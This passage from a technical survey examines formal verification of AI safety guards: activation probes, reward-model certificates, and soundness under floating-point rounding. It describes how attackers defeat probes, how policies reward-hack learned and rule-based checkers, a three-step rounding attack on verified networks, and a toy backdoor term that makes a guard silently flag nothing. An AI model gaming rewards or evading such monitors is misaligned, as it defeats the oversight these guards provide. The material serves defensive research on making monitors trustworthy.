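where A₁ and A₂ are weight matrices. With 128 ReLUs and activations of 4,096 numbers, the probe has about 524,000 weights. A prompt of 512 tokens would involve 65,536 ReLUs, since the network runs once per token. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, puts the practical reach of complete verifiers at about 100,000 units, and only for networks trained to be certifiable. Fortunately, the average splits the problem up. If each token's activation has its own box, the lowest average is the average of the lowest token scores, so a verifier can solve 512 separate problems with 128 ReLUs each.

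Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, used powers instead of ReLUs. Their polynomial probe first averages the activations over all tokens, then computes

score = b + w·x + Σ λ·(u·x)ᵏ

The sum has 64 terms for each power k from 2 to 5, and each term has its own coefficient λ and vector u. For activations of 4,096 numbers, that makes about 1.05 million parameters. The powers let the probe respond to combinations of activations that a linear probe can only add up.

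The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with many prompts written to deceive guards.

| Main model | Linear probe | ReLU-type probe | Polynomial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beats the linear one by less than one point on average. The gain is larger for some categories of harm, up to 10 percent in accuracy. Overall, though, a developer who wants an exact certificate loses little on this benchmark by using a linear probe.

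A verifier can treat the polynomial probe as a network with 256 hidden units, each computing a power of some u·x. The linear formula gives the exact range of each u·x over a box, and from that the range of its power. Adding up these ranges gives sound limits on the probe's output, but they are loose because all 256 units depend on the same x. Splitting the box into smaller boxes tightens the limits. In *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022) built a complete branch-and-bound method for polynomial image classifiers, after finding that the methods for ReLUs did not carry over easily. A similar method should work for a probe, though it could be slow with 4,096 inputs.

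Certification is easier in two cases. First, if the developer drops all powers above the second, the score is a quadratic function, and standard algorithms can find its lowest value within a given Euclidean distance to any desired precision. Second, Oldfield and colleagues let the probe stop early when its linear part is already confident, so only ambiguous prompts need a proof about the higher powers. If the probe stops at any linear score above 3 and a prompt scores 6.2, the margin is 3.2, and with the weights from the earlier example the prompt has a certified radius of 5.0.

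### Attention probes

An average over all tokens can hide a harmful sentence in a long prompt. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily:

score = (e^(q·x₁) · v·x₁ + … + e^(q·xₙ) · v·xₙ) / (e^(q·x₁) + … + e^(q·xₙ))

The vector q determines how much weight a token gets, and v determines its score. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained such probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Each token's activation at that layer has 8,192 numbers, so q and v together have 16,384 weights. The task was to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, that could lead to serious harm. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of the low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55 percent.

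The products and the softmax that make transformers hard to verify return here, but only in one layer, so errors cannot build up. With a single q and v, the division can also be removed. The denominator is always positive, so the score is above a threshold τ exactly when

e^(q·x₁) · (v·x₁ − τ) + … + e^(q·xₙ) · (v·xₙ − τ) > 0

If each token varies separately, a verifier can find the lowest value of each term and add them up. Suppose the threshold is 0, a harmful token has q·x = 2 and v·x = 3, and a harmless token has q·x = 0 and v·x = −1. The sum is e² · 3 − 1, or about 21.2. If each of the four numbers can move by up to 0.5, then in the worst case both scores fall, the harmful token's weight falls, and the harmless token's weight rises. The sum is then 11.2 − 2.5 = 8.7. If the numbers can move by up to 1, the worst sum is 5.4 − 5.4 = 0. The probe is therefore certain to flag the input for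 all moves smaller than 1.

Larger attention probes add up the scores of several heads, each with its own q, v and denominator. A verifier can still bound each head separately and add the bounds, which is sound but no longer exact.

Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones. Their alternative, MultiMax, takes the highest token score for each head instead of a weighted average. The table below uses a modified rolling attention probe. A rolling attention probe normally takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens, but this version replaces that step with MultiMax. The last column is an error rate that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

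| Guard | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Rolling attention probe with MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% | 2.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Linear probes are much worse than the alternatives in this test, unlike on WildGuardMix. They read a single layer, whereas Anthropic's probe reads every layer, which may explain part of the difference.

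MultiMax also happens to make verification easier. It has no exponentials, and a maximum can be written with ReLUs, so exact methods apply to the whole probe, including the small ReLU network that these designs place in front. Proving that the probe always flags a prompt may require checking only a few tokens. The verifier picks one token for each head, and if the lowest possible scores of these tokens add up to more than the threshold, the probe flags the prompt regardless of the other tokens' scores. Proving that the probe never flags a prompt requires limits on the scores of every token, and some of the test prompts had around a million tokens.

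Probes are still not secure in practice. Attackers who optimise against them can defeat them, and the designs of Kramár and colleagues did not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

### Which activations text can produce

A certified radius of 5.0 covers every activation within that distance, but almost none of these activations corresponds to a text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, describe the activations that prompts can produce as isolated points with holes between them. They studied steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations, and proved that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt. In tests on three small models, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering prompts from activations worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. A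 search for the text with activations nearest to the steered ones usually returned the original prompt.

A counterexample to a probe's robustness may therefore be an activation that no user can produce, but a developer cannot dismiss it for that reason. A probe's score changes gradually, so if a counterexample falls clearly below the threshold, so do all activations close enough to it, and a real prompt might produce one of those. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close activations from real prompts can come to steered ones.

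The certificate would be more useful if rewording a request moved its activations by less than the radius. The evidence is mixed. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) measured Euclidean distances between paraphrases halfway through Llama-2-13b-chat. The paraphrase the model handled worst tended to lie relatively far from the original question, so the certificate may well not cover the rewordings that matter most. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a linear direction for detecting dishonesty in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The direction's AUC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions, even when the rewording only replaced individual words. These questions were also held out from training, which may account for some of the drop.

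*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a better result for a probe that detects correct answers, with an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. However, the rewording only adds a stock phrase such as "Simply put" before the same answer.

A developer can run the large model on one rewording to measure how far the activations move, but can then run the probe on those activations too, without needing the radius. Covering all rewordings requires a limit on how far any change in the text can move the activations. The same limit is needed when the probe monitors an answer, because the large model generates that text. Proving it means analysing dozens of the large model's layers, which verifying the guard was supposed to avoid. Without it, the radius directly covers only activation changes that do not come from text, such as small numerical variations between machines.

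### Measured ranges, checked at run time

One way around the problem is to measure which activations occur, prove a property of those, and check each new activation as it arrives. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* for an Audi network that suggests a car's path from camera images. The network was too large to verify whole, and nobody could express "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels. They recorded the activations near the output for the training images and verified only the layers after them. To detect the bend, they trained a small classifier, in effect a probe, on the same activations.

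Cheng and colleagues proved that, for activations in the recorded set, the network never suggests steering far to the left when the probe detects a right bend. They could not prove the same for driving straight. Recording only each neuron's lowest and highest values was often not enough, so they sometimes tightened the set by also recording the differences between neighbouring neurons.

A developer could do the same with two probes, one that detects requests about explosives and one that detects harmful intent to build them. A linear program could prove that no activation in the recorded ranges sets off the intent probe without also setting off the explosives probe. This would show that the probes are consistent in this way, but not that either is right. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about their bend detector, noting that the guarantee is only statistical if the detector misses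 some bends.

A proof that a probe flags every activation within the ranges recorded from harmful prompts would add little. To use the proof, an application would have to check whether the activations fall within those ranges, and if it has the activations, it can run the probe instead.

The check would also flag some new prompts itself. If 4,096 coordinates varied independently, ranges recorded from a million prompts would exclude about 0.8 percent of new ones, 16 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's system refuses. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a more precise version that draws a separate box around each cluster of activations, but tighter boxes would exclude more new prompts. An application could send these prompts to a larger classifier instead of refusing them.

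### Limits on the large model's sensitivity

A Lipschitz constant K for the main model would limit how much a change in the text can change the activations. If the model multiplies any change in its word vectors by at most K, changing each vector by less than 5.0/K keeps the activations within the radius of 5.0. Such a proof would cover every permitted word substitution within that distance, without running the model on each one.

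Standard attention has no such constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that its sensitivity has a limit only within a bounded region, and that the known limits grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs. Newhouse and colleagues therefore changed the architecture and restricted the weights throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter model, with its sensitivity limited to 10, predicted 21.2 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4 percent for an unrestricted model. To match the unrestricted model, they had to let the limit rise to 10²⁶⁴.

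Even a limit of 10 would be too high for the example probe, because it would cover changes of only up to 0.5 in each word vector. Newhouse and colleagues' cap on the size of word vectors allows a length of up to 64 for vectors of 4,096 numbers. At that length, the vectors for two unrelated words would be about 90 apart. Covering a swap between them would require a limit of about 0.055, so the model would have to shrink differences between words almost twentyfold before they reached the probe.

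The figure of 10²⁶⁴ probably reflects the calculation more than the model. It combines the worst case of every layer, and the model's small activations suggest that the model operates far from this worst case. Some methods give tighter limits, including the one in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025), which applies to individual attention blocks near a given input. But a useful limit across dozens of layers would require much the same work as verifying the transformer.

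### Verifying the last few layers before the probe

A verifier could also start a few layers before the probe. For the probe on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, it might start from a set of activations at layer 28 and prove that the probe flags every activation the next three layers can produce from that set. The proof would hold for any text whose activations at layer 28 fall in the set, but 28 layers would still separate the set from the text. Each layer of this model has roughly 0.9 billion parameters, so three of them have about 20 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification contest, and they contain attention.

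The extra layers would help most with a probe that reads several layers at once. A plain box allows combinations of activations that the model cannot produce, and including the computation between those layers rules out such combinations.

Moving the probe closer to the text would also narrow the gap. A probe on layer 3 would have only three of the large model's layers between the words and its output. Researchers have verified text classifiers with at least as many layers, though those layers were far narrower. If the proof succeeded, it would cover changes to the words themselves. The probe would probably be less accurate, because the model's activations may not yet represent what a user wants after three layers. Kramár and colleagues took their activations from the middle of the model.

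## Certifying reward models

Like the guards in the previous two sections, most reward models end in a linear head, which computes the score r = w·h + b from a vector h that represents the prompt and an answer. Training compares the scores of answers to the same prompt instead of checking each score against a threshold. The better answer therefore needs to get the higher score, but adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

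A reward model also faces a more persistent search for its errors than most guards do, because training rewards the policy (the model being trained) for every high score, whether or not the answer deserved it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy for 2,000 steps. Their batch sizes imply about half a million scored answers, and larger runs involve millions. If the policy finds answers that score well without being good, the reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking.

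### Rankings, added text and corrupted steps

Let y₁ be the better of two answers to a prompt x, and y₂ the worse. A developer might want to prove that the ranking survives rewording:

for all permitted rewordings y₁′ and y₂′, r(x, y₁′) > r(x, y₂′)

To stop the policy from earning reward with length or filler, the developer could limit the gain from appended text:

for every text t of at most k tokens, r(x, y + t) − r(x, y) ≤ c

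The limit c should be close to zero for filler, but not for text that improves the answer. For reasoning, the score should also fall by at least some margin m when somebody puts an error into one step:

for every corrupted version y′ of y, r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y) − m

Each property compares two runs of the same network, as monotonicity does. With a linear head, the constant b cancels:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = w·(h₁ − h₂)

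Suppose rewording can move each vector by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. In the worst case the better answer loses ε‖w‖₂ and the worse one gains as much, so the ranking holds for all such moves exactly when

w·(h₁ − h₂) > 2ε‖w‖₂

With ‖w‖₂ = 0.64 and a gap of 3.2, each vector can move any distance less than 2.5 without changing the ranking. The probe in the previous section had the same weights and margin but a radius of 5.0, because only one vector moved. If an edit shifts both vectors by the same amount in the same direction, the shifts cancel and the ranking holds, however large the shift is.

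Appended text can raise the reward by at most ‖w‖₂ times the distance it moves the vector. The corruption property requires the vector to move far enough in a direction that lowers the reward. With these weights, a drop of 3.2 requires a move of at least 5.0. As with other heads, these calculations do not show which vectors the backbone produces for reworded, padded or corrupted answers.

### How reward models behave in tests

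*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models' rankings with 28 transformations that should not change which answer is better. Some paraphrase both answers, and others add quotation marks, typos or empty phrases. The table compares a reward model trained in the usual way with one also trained to give paraphrases similar scores. It shows the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent.

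| Type of prompt | Usual training, original | Usual training, transformed | Paraphrase training, original | Paraphrase training, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training makes rankings more stable but lowers accuracy on the original pairs. On safety prompts, the more stable model is less accurate even on the transformed inputs. Choosing a model for these prompts by certified stability would therefore have meant choosing the less accurate one.

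One transformation showed that a reward model was relying partly on format to judge mathematics answers. In the original pairs, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the model's accuracy fell from over 95 percent to 73 percent.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Skywork and Qwen, for style invariance (the score should stay the same after rephrasing) and logic sensitivity (the score should fall sharply when the logic is corrupted). On a scale from 0 to 1, rephrasing or changing the wordiness moved the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases.

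The results for logic were much less consistent. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's hardly changed. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen's score fell by the full 1.0 for some solutions and barely changed for many others.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched for tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. Adding 100 tokens raised the average score from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model from 0.237 to 0.954. The same tokens raised the score on problems from another year's competition from 0.305 to 0.924. The score from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model rose only from 0.287 to 0.352, and Qwen's fell from 0.658 to 0.437. The failed search on Qwen is weak evidence that no such tokens exist, and only a proof could rule them out.

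Qwen's design provides such a proof for text added at the end, without a verifier. Tiwari and colleagues score a whole solution by its lowest step score, and each step's score depends only on the text up to that step. Added steps can lower the minimum but not raise it, so the gain limit c is zero however many are added. The researchers therefore had to insert their tokens before the solution.

### The nearest certificates

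A limited search found no published case from 2025 or 2026 of anyone verifying a full-scale reward model by exact methods, though one may exist. Current verifiers can handle only the head because of their size limits. Several papers have similar-sounding aims but address different problems. *VeriBound* (2026) concerns statistical bounds on how well process reward models generalise, and *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concerns how well a reward network can learn from a finite sample. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) sets out, in the proof language Lean, what it would take to certify that a learned reward obeys the standard axioms of rational preference.

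The closest certificate for changes of wording comes from web search. In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used randomised smoothing to prove that replacing words with synonyms cannot move a document into the top K from below. They score 1,000 randomly altered copies of each document from 0 to 1 and average the results. The guarantee holds, with 95 percent confidence, if the gap between the average scores of the documents ranked K and K + 1 exceeds the most that synonyms can add to any lower-ranked document's average.

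That condition is demanding. Suppose a document has ten replaceable words, and each shares 90 percent of its random substitutes with its least similar synonym. Swapping all ten can then raise the document's average score by as much as 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. Smoothing also reduced a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.443 to 0.364. For a reward model, both answers may change, so the gap between their average scores would have to cover a rise in one and a fall in the other.

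A developer could also adapt erase-and-check, the method from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that tests shortened versions of a prompt. The reward would be the lowest score given to the answer or to any version of it with up to k tokens removed from the end. Appending up to k tokens could then never raise the reward above the original answer's ordinary score, whatever the size of the reward model. But cutting the end off a good answer often removes its conclusion, so good answers would get low rewards. The policy could avoid this by adding k tokens of filler after the conclusion, so the method would encourage the padding it was meant to prevent.

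Ono and colleagues certify a different kind of change, one to the head's weights. In the training method they use, the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Their certified sign-preservation radius is the smallest change to the head's weights that can reverse the advantage's sign.

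If the weights change by d, the advantage changes by d·(h − h̄), where h̄ is the average vector of the group. The most damaging d points along h − h̄, so the radius is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖₂

An answer with an advantage of 0.6 at a distance of 3 from the average has a radius of 0.2. One with an advantage of 1.5 at a distance of 30 has a radius of 0.05. The second answer gets the larger reward, but that reward depends more on the exact weights, possibly because the answer is unlike those the reward model was trained on.

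The formula for Δ is exact for the head but doesn't cover changes to the text. Ono and colleagues also give a radius of |A|/‖w‖₂ for changes to the vectors. This radius limits the combined movement of all answers in the group. If each of eight answers can move by the full amount, the guaranteed radius is 1.75 times smaller. The formula for Δ also doesn't give a safe radius for the whole reward model. The researchers prove that the head's radius is at least as large as a first-order estimate of the radius for all weights, so a smaller change that includes the backbone may reverse the sign.

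They therefore tested whether the head's radius is still informative, using a reward model built on Pythia 1B, a small language model, and 500 prompts that ask for summaries of Reddit posts. They added random noise to all the weights and recorded how often each sign stayed the same. The rank correlation between the radius and this rate was 0.72. It was 0.67 when they added noise to the word vectors instead. The radius is a good indicator of which signs are fragile, but it guarantees nothing outside the head.

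Ono and colleagues also used the radii in training, giving answers with small radii less influence and sometimes reversing their effect. For Pythia 1B, the share of summaries that a larger reward model preferred to a human-written one rose from 21 percent with the ordinary method to 60 percent. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not improve, scoring 66.0 percent compared with 66.9 percent with the ordinary method.

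### Training moves answers outside the certified sets

A local certificate covers a set of answers around known examples, but training changes which answers the policy gives. Researchers usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy gives every answer with its original probability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that the KL divergence rises steadily during reinforcement learning.

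Suppose a developer has certified sets that contain 99 percent of the answers the policy gives before training. A policy that gives only the other 1 percent, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence from the original policy of ln(100), or about 4.6. In an ordinary training run by Ono and colleagues, quality peaked at a divergence of around 100 and then fell. A policy at that distance is certain to give some certified answers only if the sets miss less than about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the original answers, which no sample could establish.

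Training pushes the policy out of the certified sets if undeserved high scores lie outside them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) suggests they often do. Slightly rewording answers rarely exposed an error, even with 50 attempts per prompt, but a model trained to search for errors found them in reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. The 27-billion-parameter model could give high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, and the largest could give them to answers without punctuation. A proof about small rewordings of normal answers would not rule out either error.

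Tiwari and colleagues observed the same problem in training. They trained policies on competition mathematics using only a process reward model's score as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9, but fewer than 4 percent of the final answers were correct. About 43 percent of the gain in reward came from style, although in the earlier tests style had seemed to have almost no effect on either 7-billion-parameter model's scores. Qwen's model, which had withstood the search for harmful tokens, rewarded very short solutions that avoided mistakes by saying little. The proven limit on its gain from added steps didn't prevent this, because the policy could raise its score without adding steps.

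A developer could issue new certificates as training proceeds. Ono and colleagues in effect do this by computing the radius for each new batch of answers, which takes almost no extra computation. The correlation between the radius and sign survival stayed stable throughout training. But a sign can survive and still be wrong, and late in training the reward model ranked only around 60 percent of pairs correctly with their method, compared with near 50 percent with the ordinary method.

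No certificate of this kind adds information about what people prefer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that M human comparisons can support, however the developer uses them. If true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average gain is at most

s · √(2 · ln(1 + 2pM))

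where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 5.2 standard deviations, and doubling the data raises it by less than 3 percent. In experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this form fitted the results closely. A perfectly verified reward model would be subject to the same limit.

### Limits on the whole function

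A property that holds for every possible answer still holds when the policy changes. One candidate is a Lipschitz limit, which prevents similar answers from getting very different scores. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a reason to want this limit. If the true reward differs by at most 1 between any two answers within a certain distance, a reward model whose scores for such a pair differ by more than 3 must be wrong about that pair. They prove that pairs scored this way increase the model's error by an amount that grows with their frequency and the size of the score difference.

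Some researchers changed how the policy learns instead of verifying the reward model, steering the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward. In their experiments, this worked better than the usual KL divergence penalty. But their theory assumes continuous answers, and they acknowledge that it doesn't address regions where the reward is flat but wrong. A Lipschitz limit wouldn't address those regions either.

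The assumption of a smooth true reward is also doubtful for reasoning, where one wrong digit can spoil a solution. If the vectors of the correct and the corrupted solution are 2 apart and the head's ‖w‖₂ is 0.64, their scores can differ by at most 1.28. Lowering ‖w‖₂ makes scores change less when an answer is reworded, but it shrinks the gaps between good and bad answers by the same factor. The backbone would have to move the vector far when an error is introduced and only slightly when the style changes, and no proof about the head can establish that it does.

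### Programs as rewards

For some tasks, a developer can replace the learned reward with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, runs the code or checks a proof. The developer can then inspect that program instead of verifying a neural network. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checks which withstand optimisation exist today only in formally grounded areas such as proof checking, program execution and the rules of games.

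Programs that check answers also make mistakes, but often less harmful ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that more than 99 percent of the answers accepted by rule-based mathematics checkers were correct. The checkers rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, often because of how the answers were formatted. Adding a small language model to re-examine rejected answers raised the trained policy's score from 55.0 to 57.3 percent. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned that language model to judge more accurately, the policy learned to get wrong answers past it after about 450 training iterations.

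*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. In one study, reversing the rewards for a random 40 percent of questions lowered a policy's final accuracy only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 percent, because the policy learned to write the word. To protect training, a certificate would have to rule out errors that a policy can learn to trigger, which a low error rate on a test set does not do.

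An attacker found incorrect patches that passed the tests on 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Even formal checkers leave room for such errors. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used the program verifier Dafny as a reward and gave partial credit for code that compiled but was not proved correct. The policy quickly learned to raise this reward, but the increase alone did not show that it wrote more verified programs.

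For mathematics and code, a program is still a better reward than a learned model with a local certificate, because the program's remaining errors are easier to find and fix. But nobody can write a program that decides whether an answer is harmful. When the Qwen Team used its safety classifier as a reward, training could steer the policy toward answers that the classifier misclassified. Current methods can certify at most the classifier's last layer.

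## Whether the proof holds for the deployed guard

A certificate is a theorem about a mathematical function with fixed weights and exact real numbers, but the deployed guard is a program that rounds numbers, runs inside other software and changes whenever its developers update it. The theorem can also be false, because verifiers have bugs.

### Rounding near the threshold

Neural networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. The result therefore depends on the number format and the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because single precision cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1.

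Most verifiers reason about the exact function, not the rounded version that the deployed guard computes. The difference matters when a proof succeeds by a tiny margin. If the lowest score in a box is 0.0000001 above the threshold, the proof is correct, but rounding in the deployed guard can push that score below the threshold.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such cases deliberately. They used the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues had built on mixed-integer programming, and ran image classifiers on five implementations of the same operations, two for ordinary processors and three for GPUs. The attack has three steps:

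1. Adjust the brightness of an image until the verifier only just certifies it.
2. Use the verifier to find the altered version of this image with the smallest margin.
3. Make random changes of less than a millionth to that version until the deployed network misclassifies it.

They also proved that borderline images exist for practically every network. If a continuous network robustly recognises some image of a class, but doesn't assign every image to that class, then it has images whose certified margin is positive but arbitrarily small.

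The attacker in this scenario picks the image at the centre of the certified set, whereas the developer of a guard picks the sets to certify. The developer can also insist on a margin larger than any rounding error. For a linear guard this margin is easy to calculate. When a computer multiplies and adds n pairs of numbers, in any order, the worst-case error is about

n · u · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

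where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. In single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴. The example probe from the section on activations has 4,096 weights whose absolute values add up to 40.96. If no activation is larger than 1, the error is at most 4,096 × 2⁻²⁴ × 40.96, or about 0.01. A proof that the score clears the threshold by more than 0.01 therefore also holds for the rounded probe.

For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, u is 2⁻⁸, and the same formula gives a worst-case error of about 655, which is too large to be useful. But GPUs usually add up the products in a more precise format, so the remaining error comes mainly from rounding the activations, which can shift the score by at most 2⁻⁸ × 40.96 = 0.16.

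A margin of this kind protects against accidents but not against a malicious supplier. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks with backdoors that react to the format or order of the operations. In a toy version, somebody adds the following term to a guard's score:

−1000 · ReLU(1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴))

In exact arithmetic the term is zero, so a verifier that computes in double precision finds a normal guard. In single precision the term is −1000, and the guard never flags anything. Every verifier tested in the study missed backdoors of this general kind. More precise verification would not help, because it would more closely describe the exact function, which nobody deploys. Companies that download a guard with its certificate should therefore be wary. Both studies mention one remedy, a quantised guard that computes with integers or fixed-point numbers, so that the order of additions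 doesn't matter and the rounding error has a known limit. The developer then has to verify the quantised weights, not the originals.

### Rounding in the model that a probe reads

A probe's inputs are the large model's activations, which are also computed with rounding. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations depending on how many other people are using the service.

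*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on 768 probes that read Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each probe was trained at a batch size of four in one number format, then tested at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in up to three formats. The tasks were to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and to detect spam text messages.

In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved a prompt's activations by 0.5 to 1.3 percent of their length. For an activation of length 100, that is a shift of about 1, well within the certified radius of 5.0 from the earlier example. The probes were correspondingly stable. The table shows how often a probe's verdict on the same example differed between two runs.

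| Where the probe reads | All examples | Same generated text | Different generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the end of the prompt, about one verdict in 1,300 changed. These verdicts were for examples close to the threshold, where the certified radius is close to zero anyway. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

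Verdicts on generated text changed more often because the text changed. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the answer then continues differently. In bfloat16, changing the batch size led to different text within the first 20 tokens in a quarter of cases. A certificate for the probe still holds in these cases, but an auditor who replays a logged conversation may get a different answer and a different verdict.

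Most of this doesn't show up in accuracy figures. At the 20th token, 2.76 percent of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average because the new errors and new correct verdicts nearly cancelled out. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than those tested, because they work on harder examples and at thresholds that allow few false alarms. Production servers also use larger batches.

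One combination, Gemma in the 16-bit format float16, failed completely. Gemma's activations exceeded the largest number the format can represent, and from the middle layer onwards they all became "not a number", an error value. In most programming languages, a greater-than comparison with this value is false, so a probe that flags scores above a threshold would silently pass everything.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

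The yearly contest penalises wrong verdicts and missing or invalid counterexamples, which Ladner and colleagues count together. The table also shows how many of these came from safeNLP, the set of problems about small text filters that Casadio and colleagues contributed.

| Tool | Penalties in 2026 | Of these, on safeNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 |
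| SuperSimple | 14 | 0 |
| ACT | 10 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 1 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 0 |

Agate received 955 penalties, but its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out. On safeNLP it received 661 penalties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 662 of the benchmark's problems, so Agate was probably right that nearly all of the problems it was penalised on had counterexamples. An invalid counterexample wastes a developer's time. A false UNSAT is more dangerous because the developer then deploys a guard with a false certificate.

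NeuralSAT and nnenum are established tools, and 140 of their 152 penalties came from the problems that most resemble a guard. It is not clear from the totals how many penalties were for false proofs. Some may result from a stricter check of counterexamples, because the safeNLP boxes are so narrow that rounding a counterexample's last digit can put it just outside one.

A low number of penalties is weak evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for the highest and lowest outputs. If it finds no violation, it can answer UNSAT, although its developer states that these answers are unsound. The contest credited it with 204 proved properties and recorded only two errors. The organisers can usually expose a false UNSAT only if another tool finds a counterexample, which may not happen on hard problems. In 2023, Marabou's team reported proofs for all the vision-transformer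 problems, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

### Hidden counterexamples

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built test problems whose answers are known in advance. They chose a random point within the permitted distance of an input, then trained a network to misclassify that point while classifying the surrounding points correctly, although these aims conflict. They kept the error at the planted point small, because a large error would help attacks find it. They also reused attacks from several recent rounds of training, since defending against a new attack often makes the network vulnerable to an earlier one again. They then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could find.

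The collection has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. It also includes ordinary problems, so developers cannot assume that every problem has a counterexample. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

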